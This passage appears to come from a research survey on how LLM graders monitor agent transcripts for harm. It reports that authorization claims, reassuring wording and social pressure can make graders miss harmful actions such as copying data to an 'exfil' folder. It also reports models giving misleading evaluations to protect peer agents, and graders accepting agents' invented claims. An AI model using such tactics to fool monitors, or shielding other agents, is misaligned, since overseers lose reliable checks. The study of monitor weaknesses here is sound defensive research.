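A grader given both the transcript and the tools made fewer tool calls than the state-only grader, although combining them seems simpler than running two graders. Across the 150 OS-Harm runs, the combined grader made 12.6 tool calls per run and the state-only grader made 24.1, with the same budget. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the figures were 7.4 and 18.5. The pattern was the same when the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the grading model on half of the runs.

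Setia and colleagues conclude that a grader given an account of what happened stops checking for itself. In one browser run, the state-only grader found the harm, but the combined grader read the transcript and reported none. A more charitable explanation for the lower average is that a transcript shows the grader where to look, making many checks unnecessary. The experiment doesn't show how many of the missing calls would have been useful.

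The detection figures give some support to the charitable reading. The paper's abstract says the combined grader missed more harms than the state-only grader, but its tables show this only in the browser environment, and by one case. In the other two environments, the combined grader caught slightly more. It did worse than the two separate graders, most clearly in OS-Harm, where it caught 42 harms and raised 14 false alarms, while they caught 47 and raised 15.

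Access to the environment does help a grader that already has the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same models judged task success on 516 transcripts with and without such access. Access raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. The DeepSeek grader's score also rose when it was allowed more rounds of investigation, so a grader that stops early may well lose accuracy. *AJ-Bench* did not test a grader without the transcript, so it could not have shown the drop in effort that Setia and colleagues found.

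Giving a grader more text helps less than giving it more access. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash complete agent transcripts, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's grading program. (This is a different team from the Ye and colleagues who tested emotional tone.) Across more than 2,000 transcripts, software rules had found 27 safety violations by comparing the agents' tool calls with a list of forbidden actions. The grader missed 12 of them, or 44%, and sometimes excused the agent's actions in its explanations. When the researchers also gave it the full service logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two new false alarms.

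The rules checked tool calls that were already in the transcript, so the grader had the evidence but failed to apply the rule to it. The 44% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 27 violations. It also excludes harms that the rules missed, and fixed rules can miss many. In the file-system environment, Setia and colleagues often changed a folder, a file name or an encoding while keeping the harm the same. The benchmark's original checks then caught only 8 of the 44 harms.

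### The same harmful command with more reassuring wording

Setia and colleagues also ran a small experiment on wording itself. In each of two tasks, the agent ran the same harmful command every time, with the same effect on the files. One task copied a user's access log to a folder named "stolen_user_data", and the other copied two private files to a folder named "exfil", short for exfiltration. The researchers wrote five versions of each task and ran each version three times, for 30 runs in total.

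They never wrote the agent's account themselves. They changed what the task asked the agent to report, and in the last version they also changed how the task described the situation:

| Version of the task | Transcript grader caught | State-only and combined graders caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Short introduction, one-line confirmation | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Same introduction, summary of the work | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
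| Same introduction, statement of compliance | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Authorization claim, statement of compliance | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Asking for a more reassuring report had no clear effect. Detection was 3 of 6 when the request was for a one-line confirmation and 4 of 6 when it was for a statement of compliance. Detection fell to 1 of 6 when the researchers kept the request for a statement of compliance but replaced the introduction with one that places the agent in an isolated lab, under a lead security engineer, during an authorized procedure. The whole drop came from the access-log task, which went from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3, while the other task stayed at 1 of 3.

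The authorization adds a claim rather than changing the tone, and it comes from the person who set the task, not from the agent. A grader that passed these runs may have believed the claim without proof. That error is dangerous because anyone who can write the agent's instructions can add such a claim without changing what the agent does.

Neither drop is statistically significant, and the experiment was too small for any drop to be significant. With three runs per version, the largest possible change on a single task is from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3, for which Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives *p* = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For both tasks together, the observed change from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6 gives *p* = 0.24, and even a fall to 0 of 6 would have given 0.06. The versions without the authorization claim ranged from 2 to 4 of 6, so 1 of 6 isn't far outside the ordinary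 variation.

A test of only six runs can suggest what to study next, and it can rule out very large effects of the requested report, such as a drop from near-certain detection to none. But it would often miss a moderate effect, such as a drop from 60% to 40%.

The comparison has two other limits. With some of the more elaborate wordings, the agent added commands to check that the copy had worked, so the transcript contained more evidence of orderly work as well as a more reassuring report. The reports were also truthful, so the experiment doesn't cover the false reports of success that Advani studied. A separate attempt to obtain a false report failed because the agent refused to confirm a deletion that had never happened.

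The state-only grader's steady 6 of 6 mainly shows that the experiment worked as planned, since a grader that can't see the wording can't react to it. The combined grader's 6 of 6 is more informative because, according to the methods section, it also had the transcript (one figure caption contradicts this). The authorization claim didn't mislead it in any of the six runs, which suggests that a grader may not need to be kept from reading the agent's account if it can also check the files. But the combined grader had also caught all six harms under the bare command, when the transcript grader missed two, so these were easy cases for any grader that could look at the files.

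### The reasons the transcript grader gave

Setia and colleagues searched the transcript grader's explanations from all their file-system and browser runs for phrases that present an action as legitimate. Such phrases appeared in 27 of the 31 explanations for missed harms. Phrases meaning "as instructed" appeared in 52% of the explanations for missed harms but in only one of the 35 explanations for harms the grader caught. Phrases meaning "routine" appeared in 35% of the explanations for missed harms and in none of those for caught harms. Words about authorization, however, were about as common in explanations for caught harms (54%) as in those for missed harms (55%).

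That last result seems to contradict the experiment on wording, possibly because the search was flawed. It looked for "authorized" anywhere in the text, so it would also have matched "unauthorized", a natural word to use when reporting a theft. Nobody has yet read the matches by hand, and a grader's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. The counts do suggest that this grader often treated obedience to the user as a sign of safety, which is the wrong inference in tasks where the user requests the theft.

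*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides larger-scale evidence on the agent's own prose, though it concerns task success instead of harm. It reports that altering the agent's reasoning text while keeping its actions fixed raised graders' false passes by up to 90% in relative terms.

### Planting one fault in a correct run

In the experiments by Setia and colleagues, harmful and harmless runs differed in many ways. Mohammadi avoids this by simulating a support desk that handles refund requests. The agent is a script, not a language model, and follows a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, then refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and reply.

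The script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types, by changing a single step of a correct run and replaying the rest. Each faulty run differs from its correct original in one known respect, so nobody has to label the runs. The faults are procedural, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, and few would count as unsafe outside a company that handles money.

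Four of the six types leave the final reply unchanged. For example, an agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds the full price sends the customer the same message as one that checked first. Mohammadi gave one grader, Qwen2.5 14B, only the customer's request and this reply. A second grader, using the same model, saw every step and was told to check each one against the procedure.

### Why recall can be high without any detection

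Researchers usually summarize such a test by the grader's recall, the share of faulty runs it flags. The reply-only grader had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four fault types that don't change the reply, even though it could not have detected them.

Pairing each faulty run with its clean original shows what went wrong. For pair *i*, let *F*ᵢ be 1 if the grader flags the faulty run and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C*ᵢ be the same for the clean original. Over *n* pairs, the paired discrimination is

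Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ),

which equals the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals. A perfect grader scores +1. A grader that flags everything scores 0, because it also flags every original. When a fault doesn't reach the grader's input, the two runs look identical, so *F*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ in every pair and Δ is 0 whatever the recall. (If the grader's verdicts vary at random, this holds on average.)

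The table gives both measures for the two graders. Recall covers all 50 faults of each type, while Δ covers the 251 of the 300 faults whose originals the graders also judged:

| Planted fault | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: Δ | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
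| Skipped the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| *Clean runs flagged* | *33%* | – | *0%* | – |

The recall on the first four types only reflects which correct replies the grader flagged. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent passed on a case because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to somebody else. Its recall was therefore 34% on faults that could occur in any kind of case, close to the 33% of all clean runs that it flagged. Recall was about 75% on skipped checks and wrong amounts, which occurred only in cases where a refund was due.

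A repeat of the test gave further evidence that these figures mean little. Two months later, Mohammadi tested the same model and replies on a newer version of the program that runs the model. Recall on the same four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still 0.

Over all six types, the reply-only grader's recall was 61%, but its Δ was only +0.16. Recall was most misleading for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a recall of 99% and a Δ of −0.01.

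Pairing also helps in studying tone. If a grader generally trusts courteous replies or distrusts refunds, it reacts the same way to both runs in a pair, so the effect cancels out as long as the reply is unchanged. Most tests of agent graders lack such pairs. Setia and colleagues' 53%, for instance, is a recall rate, although the transcript grader raised few false alarms, so the figure is unlikely to reflect mostly indiscriminate flagging.

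### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The step-checking grader flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. A hundred clean runs are too few to show that the grader is safe to deploy, since its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, about 40% of the grader's flags would be wrong.

This grader had two advantages over the reply-only one, because it saw more and also had different instructions. Mohammadi separated them by testing every combination. The results for faults that leave the reply unchanged are as follows:

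| What the grader saw | Δ when asked to judge the reply | Δ when asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | −0.01 |
| All steps | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction could help a grader that did not see the agent's steps. Among graders that did see them, even one told to judge only the reply noticed most faults, including every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check. It did much worse on less conspicuous errors, catching 32 of 50 requests with an invented product code and 6 of 50 redundant lookups. A developer who shows a grader the full transcript but still asks about the quality of the reply could therefore miss faults that the same grader would find if told to look for them.

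### Invented promises in the final reply

The step-checking grader was much worse at judging the reply itself. In 50 runs, Mohammadi left the procedure intact and added one of four false sentences to the end of the reply. The sentences promised a replacement, a canceled subscription, a courier or a voucher, none of which the tool results supported. The procedure in the grader's prompt explicitly required the agent to assert only what the results supported.

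Showing the grader all the steps made almost no difference here. Δ was +0.18 with all the steps and +0.16 with only the reply. In one run, the reply ended by saying that the agent had canceled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The grader that saw all the steps went through all six, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of this grader's 41 misses, its explanation mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

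Nearly all the grader's successes came from one sentence, in which the agent said it had credited the customer with a €10 voucher as an apology. The grader caught that sentence in 8 out of 8 runs and the other three only once in 42 runs. The apology didn't stop the grader from catching the false claim. But the sentence also mentions money, and the procedure is largely about paying the exact amount, so the experiment can't show which part of the sentence led the grader to catch it. Mohammadi noticed the pattern only afterwards, and four sentences are too few to show what makes a false promise easy to catch.

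This is perhaps the study's most worrying result for safety grading. An agent's closing message often contains claims about what it did or didn't do, and a grader that carefully reviews each action may still not check those claims against the record. The finding comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model, and larger models may do better.

### Faults that an agent made by itself

Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. To check, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B play the support agent in 60 cases and used software rules to find its errors. The rules identified 13 faulty runs, and in every one the agent had stopped before finishing the job.

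The step-checking grader caught only 6 of these 13, although it caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. The agent's replies may explain the difference. In the planted cases, the customer received a stock message saying that the agent was looking into the request, which made it clear that the work was unfinished. In all seven natural cases that the grader missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded as if the matter were resolved.

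The reply-only grader caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking grader. Some of those 47 may have been faulty, because the rules can't detect redundant lookups or invented promises. The same model played both agent and grader, which could have made it unusually ready to accept the replies. Seven misses can't prove that the finished-sounding replies misled the step-checking grader, which had instructions to check every step, but they fit Advani's finding that graders give too much credit to agents that report success.

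## Experiments that put social pressure on the grader

Researchers use "sycophancy" for two effects. One is a preference for agreeable text. For example, the chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering replies more often than people did. The other is giving way to someone who addresses the grader directly, such as by disputing its verdict or telling it what will happen to the model it is grading. Experiments on this direct pressure have found some of the largest reported changes in verdicts, above 90% in one task. But polite transcripts don't put this kind of pressure on the grader, so these results provide little evidence about tone unless the two effects are correlated.

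### Arguing with a grader after its verdict

The broadest test is *Jagged Judges* (2026), in which researchers at Meta gave 14 judging tasks to nine graders from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the six safety tasks, the graders judged 100 items from each of three public datasets (WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF), once as safe or unsafe and once on a scale from 1 to 5. The other tasks cover toxicity, AI-written text and answers to political questions.

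After each verdict, a challenger disputed it for up to ten turns in one of six ways:

- *Mild doubt*: a request to reconsider, with no reasons.
- *Counterargument*: an argument for the opposite verdict.
- *Expert*: the same kind of argument, attributed to an experienced specialist.
- *Three reviewers*: a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, with their arguments.
- *Mixture*: the four scripted challenges in random order.
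- *Adaptive persuader*: another language model that read the conversation and wrote a new argument each turn.

The table shows the percentage of safety verdicts that had changed by the end, averaged over the nine graders. On the five-point scale, a change generally had to be at least two points to count:

| Pressure | WildGuard, yes/no | WildGuard, 1–5 | AEGIS, yes/no | AEGIS, 1–5 | HH-RLHF, yes/no | HH-RLHF, 1–5 |
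|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (identical input again)* | *6.4* | *1.6* | *9.0* | *4.3* | *3.2* | *1.8* |
| Mild doubt | 28.0 | 11.9 | 33.4 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.6 |
| Counterargument | 17.9 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 2.2 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Expert | 20.3 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 6.7 |
| Three reviewers | 29.0 | 39.5 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| Mixture | 28.2 | 21.1 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 16.1 |
| Adaptive persuader (any of three) | 69.7 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 81.8 |

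On yes/no safety verdicts, every kind of pressure had an effect well above the noise floor. On the five-point scale, ten rounds of a counterargument changed about as many scores as repeating the input did. The claim about three reviewers changed far more scores, although it also consisted of arguments for the opposite verdict.

*Jagged Judges* summarizes its results in three ranges, which are easy to misread:

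- Verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time under trivial alterations. This is the range across graders, averaged over all tasks and three tests: repeating the input, adding a random string to the instructions, and swapping the order of two arguments.
- They changed 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pushback. These figures match the yes/no tasks under the three-reviewers claim, after ten turns. The 71% comes from detecting AI-written text, and the safety tasks range from 29% to 44%.
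- They changed 62% to 91% of the time under an adaptive persuader. Three models took turns as the persuader, and a verdict counts as changed if any one of them succeeded. A single persuader changed 55% of yes/no verdicts and 45% of five-point scores on average.

A single challenge had a smaller effect than ten. Averaged over all six datasets, the first turn of scripted pressure changed between 14% (mild doubt) and 32% (three reviewers) of yes/no verdicts.

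The researchers also chose items that graders were likely to find difficult. When they repeated the WildGuard yes/no task with a random sample, the five scripted kinds of pressure changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, down from 18% to 29%. The adaptive persuader still changed 70%. Scripted pressure therefore shifts borderline items more easily, as the toy model with a fixed threshold predicts, but a persistent, adaptive persuader can change many ordinary verdicts too.

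A grader's stability under trivial alterations to its input did not predict how well it resisted pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts after trivial alterations, 2%, but changed an average of 49% across the six kinds of pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed the most after trivial alterations, 9%, but only 19% under pressure. The graders that resisted pressure best were Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models, the only three that ran with reasoning turned on. Grok-4.1 without reasoning changed 35% of its verdicts under pressure. This suggests that reasoning may help, but a comparison between one pair of related models is thin evidence.

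### Why most changes were for the worse

Five of the six datasets have correct labels. On these, 56% to 63% of the graders' changes under scripted pressure were away from the correct label, as were 70% under the adaptive persuader. Pressure therefore generally made the graders less accurate.

This doesn't mean that they gave up correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The challenger always argued against whatever the grader had said, so a grader that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts to lose. Suppose that a grader is right on a share *a* of yes/no items, and that pressure changes a fraction *r* of its right verdicts and *w* of its wrong ones. The share of changes that are for the worse is

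*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

If right and wrong verdicts are equally easy to change, the share of changes that turn a right verdict wrong equals the grader's original accuracy, *a*. In an invented example, a grader gets 75 of 100 verdicts right, and pressure changes 12 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the changes make a right verdict wrong, and accuracy falls from 75% to 71%, but pressure changes only 16% of the right verdicts, compared with 32% of the wrong ones. A 60% share would show that right verdicts are easier to change only if the grader's original accuracy was below 60%.

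Pressure did not consistently make graders more lenient. On the yes/no safety tasks, between 49% and 61% of changes were toward "unsafe". On the five-point scale, only 22% to 37% were, so most changes were toward "safe". These shares also depend on how many items each grader had originally called safe, because the challenger always argued against the grader's original judgment.

### Telling the grader what its verdict will cause

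Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested pressure that involves no argument. They kept 1,520 replies the same and added a short note to the grader's instructions about the consequences for the graded model. In one version of the note, low-scoring models would be retrained. In another, they would be permanently removed from service, and in a third, high-scoring models would reach millions of users. Three graders (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) judged every reply under each note and with no note, for a planned total of 18,240 verdicts.

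The replies were safe answers, borderline answers that were subtly harmful or misleading, refusals, or overtly harmful answers. The largest shift on a safety benchmark came from DeepSeek-R1 on borderline answers to HarmBench requests. It flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe when given no note and 23.3% when told about deployment to millions of users. The warning about permanent removal, arguably the most serious consequence, lowered the figure only to 30.8%.

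Most shifts were much smaller. The table averages the change in the percentage flagged over the three graders and the three notes, using the detailed results that Gupta and colleagues published for the two safety benchmarks:

| Kind of reply | HarmBench (points) | WildGuard (points) | Range of single results (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −2.0 | +0.2 | −3.9 to +2.9 |
| Borderline | −5.9 | −1.3 | −9.8 to +2.4 |
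| Overtly harmful | −2.2 | −0.8 | −5.3 to +2.7 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 | −1.3 to +2.5 |

The effect on overtly harmful replies was weak and mixed. A drop in flags can also be an improvement, since flagging fewer safe replies means fewer false alarms.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment note to make graders stricter, since approving an unsafe model for millions of users could do great harm. They call the opposite result a paradox. But a high score benefits the graded model under all three notes, so a grader that favored the model would be lenient each time. The stated consequences may also hardly matter. The notes describe the grading as part of a monitoring program or a safety audit, and the experiment had no neutral note of similar length to show the effect of extra context.

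### How strong the evidence for leniency is

The claim of a general bias toward leniency rests on a count. Gupta and colleagues divide the results for the two safety benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, kind of reply and note. They report that 58 cells were "lenient", which would happen less than once in 1,000 times if each cell were a coin toss.

The count of 58 "lenient" cells includes cells that did not change. Even with those, the total should be 56, because the detailed results show 46 decreases, 10 zeros and 16 increases. Six of the zeros come from refusals that Qwen never flagged, so no note could have made it more lenient on them. Leaving out all the zeros gives 46 decreases out of 62, which is still very unlikely for independent coin tosses (probability about 0.0001).

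However, the cells aren't independent, because for each grader and set of replies, all three notes are compared with the same verdicts given without a note. If that baseline was a little high by chance, all three cells would look lenient. Averaging across the notes leaves 24 results, of which 17 are more lenient, five are stricter and two are unchanged. The corresponding probability is about 0.008, which is still too low because all three graders judged the same replies.

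The results also differed between the two benchmarks. On HarmBench, 30 cells went down and three went up. On WildGuard, 16 went down and 13 went up, and 10 of the 16 decreases came from DeepSeek-V3. The average shift was −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard. A third benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of ordinary questions and isn't part of the 72 cells. All nine of its results for refusals moved toward "unsafe".

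The notes probably made these graders more lenient on HarmBench, especially on borderline replies, but the evidence for a general effect is weak. Gupta and colleagues also did not repeat the baseline to measure how much the results vary by chance. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which shifted the most and was the only grader they ran with deliberate randomness, at temperature 0.6.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning texts for signs that the model had considered the consequences, and found none. They searched only for keywords, so they could have missed a paraphrase. The lack of any matches is also surprising, because the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which are likely to appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Until someone reads a sample of the reasoning, the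 result is weak evidence that the effect was hidden.

Other experiments find a similar bias when the stakes are part of a longer scenario. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, had eight models carry out tasks that could lead to another agent's shutdown, such as grading its work, and found that they sometimes gave misleading evaluations to protect it. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five models. In four of them, the effect was about as large when a human employee would be fired instead. However, these graders also had a record of past cooperation with the agent or employee, which gave them more reason to be partial than a single sentence about the stakes would.

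### The same counterargument as a follow-up or side by side

In *Jagged Judges*, the challenger added both new arguments and the pressure of a conversation. Kim and Khashabi (2025) separated the two in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, each with reasoning, and showed one model the other's answer in two ways. In the conversational version, a user presented the other answer as a follow-up to the model's own. In the side-by-side version, the model saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one.

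On average, the eight models accepted the other answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when the two answers were shown side by side. Seven of the eight followed this pattern, with the largest gap for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% against 56.5%). GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 37.6% as a follow-up and 46.1% side by side.

The model gave up its own correct answers 45% of the time in conversation and 31% of the time side by side. It gave up wrong answers more often, 66% and 56% of the time. Since the sample contained roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 60% of the changes in conversation were improvements, the reverse of what *Jagged Judges* found. The difference fits the calculation above, because the share of changes for the worse depends heavily on how often the grader was right initially.

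Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user disagreed. A short, confident statement of the other answer, with no reasons, persuaded the model 84.5% of the time, considerably more often than the full reasoning did. When a formal message presented the same bare answer for assessment, the rate was only 24.1%. This contrast is the closest these experiments come to a test of tone, since both messages propose the same answer without support. But only the formal message included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account. The questions also had single correct answers, in subjects such as medicine and logic, and did not involve judging the safety of a reply.

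### A false review in the grader's instructions

A grader can face pressure without any conversation if its instructions include an earlier reviewer's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four graders that had the full agent transcript and tools for checking the environment state. They first recorded each grader's majority verdict over three runs, then repeated the grading with a false note that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion.

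The note led graders to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the dataset. Across five datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. In one run, the grader confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the new database, then failed the agent anyway in deference to the expert. The graders were judging task success rather than safety, but the results show that pressure can sway a grader even when it has access to the environment.

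Brown and colleagues traced the effect to what the note claimed. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted particular errors had a large effect, while one that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. Confident claims also had a larger effect than tentative ones, though hedging changes a claim's meaning as well as its tone.

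On four of the five datasets, graders were easier to push toward "fail" than toward "pass", the opposite of the leniency that Gupta and colleagues report.

### How far this applies to a polite transcript

Most safety grading is a single pass in which nobody disputes the verdict, as *Jagged Judges* acknowledges. Its rates of 25% to 71% and 62% to 91% come from tests in which somebody disputes a verdict up to ten times, so they don't estimate how many verdicts would change because a transcript sounds polite. Its rates under trivial alterations are the most relevant to ordinary one-pass grading, and they measure noise.

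The notes used by Gupta and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues are closer to normal practice, because the grader still gives only one verdict. But both notes add a claim to the grader's instructions, and a grader has more reason to follow its instructions than anything the agent says. When Brown and colleagues moved their note into the transcript, as if the agent had written it, its effect fell by roughly half. Even there, the note included the claim that an expert had reached a verdict, which is more than polite wording alone.

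A grader that changes its verdicts under pressure might also favor agreeable text, but none of these experiments tested both on the same graders. The available evidence doesn't suggest a close connection. In *Jagged Judges*, even different kinds of pressure tended to change different verdicts, with a rank correlation of only 0.36 between mild doubt and the three-reviewers claim. GPT-4o mini was the most easily misled of the language-model graders in Zhou and colleagues' experiment on added text, but Kim and Khashabi found it less willing than average to accept a user's rebuttal.

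A defendant's plea is a closer parallel to an agent's apology, and it doesn't always help the defendant. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors and found that an emotional plea could make verdicts harsher. Other text around an answer can also raise or lower its rating. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) showed graders other models' answers alongside the one they were rating. When those answers were all correct, one grader rated the same answer higher, while four others rated it lower.

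The rates under pressure apply where someone can contest a verdict, such as in an automated appeal against a moderation decision. The results with false notes apply where a cheaper grader screens transcripts first and passes its assessment to a stronger one. A polite transcript that misled the first grader could then influence the second through that assessment, even if the transcript's tone had no direct effect on the second grader.

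## Trials of methods that make graders less sensitive to tone

A developer who finds that tone affects a grader can reword the rubric, grade each reply several times, combine several graders or train a new one. Researchers have tried all four, but the trials that measured safety verdicts were mainly of the first three. Most of the others measured which of two answers a grader preferred.

These methods can also overcorrect. A grader that has learned to treat apologies as suspicious would catch more disguised harmful replies, but it might label ordinary refusals unsafe too.

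### Two rubrics on the same model

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same replies under a long rubric and a short one, so differences beyond the noise floor come from the instructions. The table gives the flip rates in percent:

| Added text | Long rubric | Short rubric |
|---|---|---|
| *On harmful replies:* | | |
| Disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Show of safety reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 |
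| Moralizing close | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Educational preface | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Token refusal | 19.9 | 1.7 |
| *On refusals:* | | |
| Lecture about harm | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Opening that mentions weapons | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| False announcement of the requested information | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Under the short rubric, the token refusal flipped 5 correct verdicts instead of 58. The shorter prompt is also slightly cheaper to run.

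The short rubric did not achieve this by making the grader call everything unsafe, and any increase in false alarms seems small. The published counts and percentages imply that, before any text was added, the grader wrongly flagged between 34 and 43 of the 300 refusals under either rubric, though some of these are probably errors in the benchmark's labels. Under the short rubric, the lecture caused six new false alarms and removed none, but this isn't significant after correction for nine tests. The opening that mentions weapons caused four new false alarms and removed 12.

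The reason the short rubric worked better is less clear. Both rubrics include an instruction to ignore tone, and the long one even describes the trick of refusing first and then answering. The difference may come from how they define harm. The long rubric requires "operationally useful" content and gives steps, methods, code and recipes as examples. Malware fits that description, but a persuasive false news article doesn't. That would explain why the token refusal flipped many verdicts on disinformation but none on malware. The short rubric requires "specific, convincing, actionable" content, which describes a false article better.

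The long rubric also states twice that refusing or moralizing alone is not unsafe. The grader may have applied this rule to replies that refused and then gave instructions. Zhou and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the rubrics differ in too many ways for the result to show that shortness itself helps.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a grader's verdict on one criterion can shift depending on which other criteria it grades at the same time. Both of Zhou and colleagues' rubrics require the grader to answer a question about refusal before one about harm, so a rubric that covers only harm might work even better.

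The improvement comes from one small model. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was stable under the long rubric, so the rubric doesn't cause the same problem for every grader.

### Warning the grader, or having it criticize its own verdict

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested newer graders on pairs of answers to questions that mostly have a factual answer. They compared three remedies:

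- *Warning*: the prompt names the bias before the grader sees the answers.
- *Self-critique*: the grader gives a verdict, examines it for bias and then decides again.
- *Trained critic*: a separate model, trained to detect biased verdicts, writes the critique instead.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the grader chose the correct answer, out of about 500 per test:

| Misleading feature | Grader | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
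|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| Positive tone | gpt-oss-120b | 86.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
| Positive tone | Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Confident phrasing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Confident phrasing | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| Confident phrasing | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 91.6 |

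For these two features, the warning and the self-critique added at most about 4 points. They helped more against fabricated citations, which add a claim. With fabricated citations, the warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, and the self-critique raised it to 65.6%.

A self-critique requires extra passes through the model, whereas a warning adds only a few words to the prompt. But a developer can use a self-critique without knowing which bias to look for. When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on positive tone was 90.2%, about the same as when the prompt named the bias.

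In Yin and colleagues' test of confident phrasing, the wrong answer always sounds confident and the correct one hesitant, so a grader could score 100% by choosing the hesitant answer every time. A higher score could therefore mean that the grader ignores confident phrasing or that it now penalizes it. Telling these apart would have required pairs in which the correct answer was the confident one.

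Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 are the newest graders in the trials described here. None of them tested models released in late 2026, so it is unknown how much those models need these methods.

### Grading the same text three times

Repeat scoring removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose that a grader wrongly calls a particular reply "safe" with probability *q* each time it sees it. The majority of three independent gradings is then wrong with probability

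3*q*² − 2*q*³.

The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if *q* is 10% and 97.2% of the time if *q* is 90%, so repetition makes an error more likely in the second case.

The token refusal mostly produced errors that recurred across repeated gradings. Taking the majority of three gradings lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and 14.4% of the verdicts flipped in all three. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent. The educational preface flipped 12.3% of its verdicts in a single grading and 11.9% in all three.

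Repeat scoring triples the cost of grading. It is still worthwhile for a grader with a high noise floor, such as DeepSeek-Chat in the same experiment, but it doesn't fix tone bias.

### Panels of graders

A panel of graders can correct a systematic error if its members make different errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined their 11 graders into three "juries" that decide by majority vote. One consisted of the larger models from each family and another of the smaller ones. For the third, "Strong", they chose Command R Plus because it was resistant to added text, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because those two agreed well with people and had opposite position biases.

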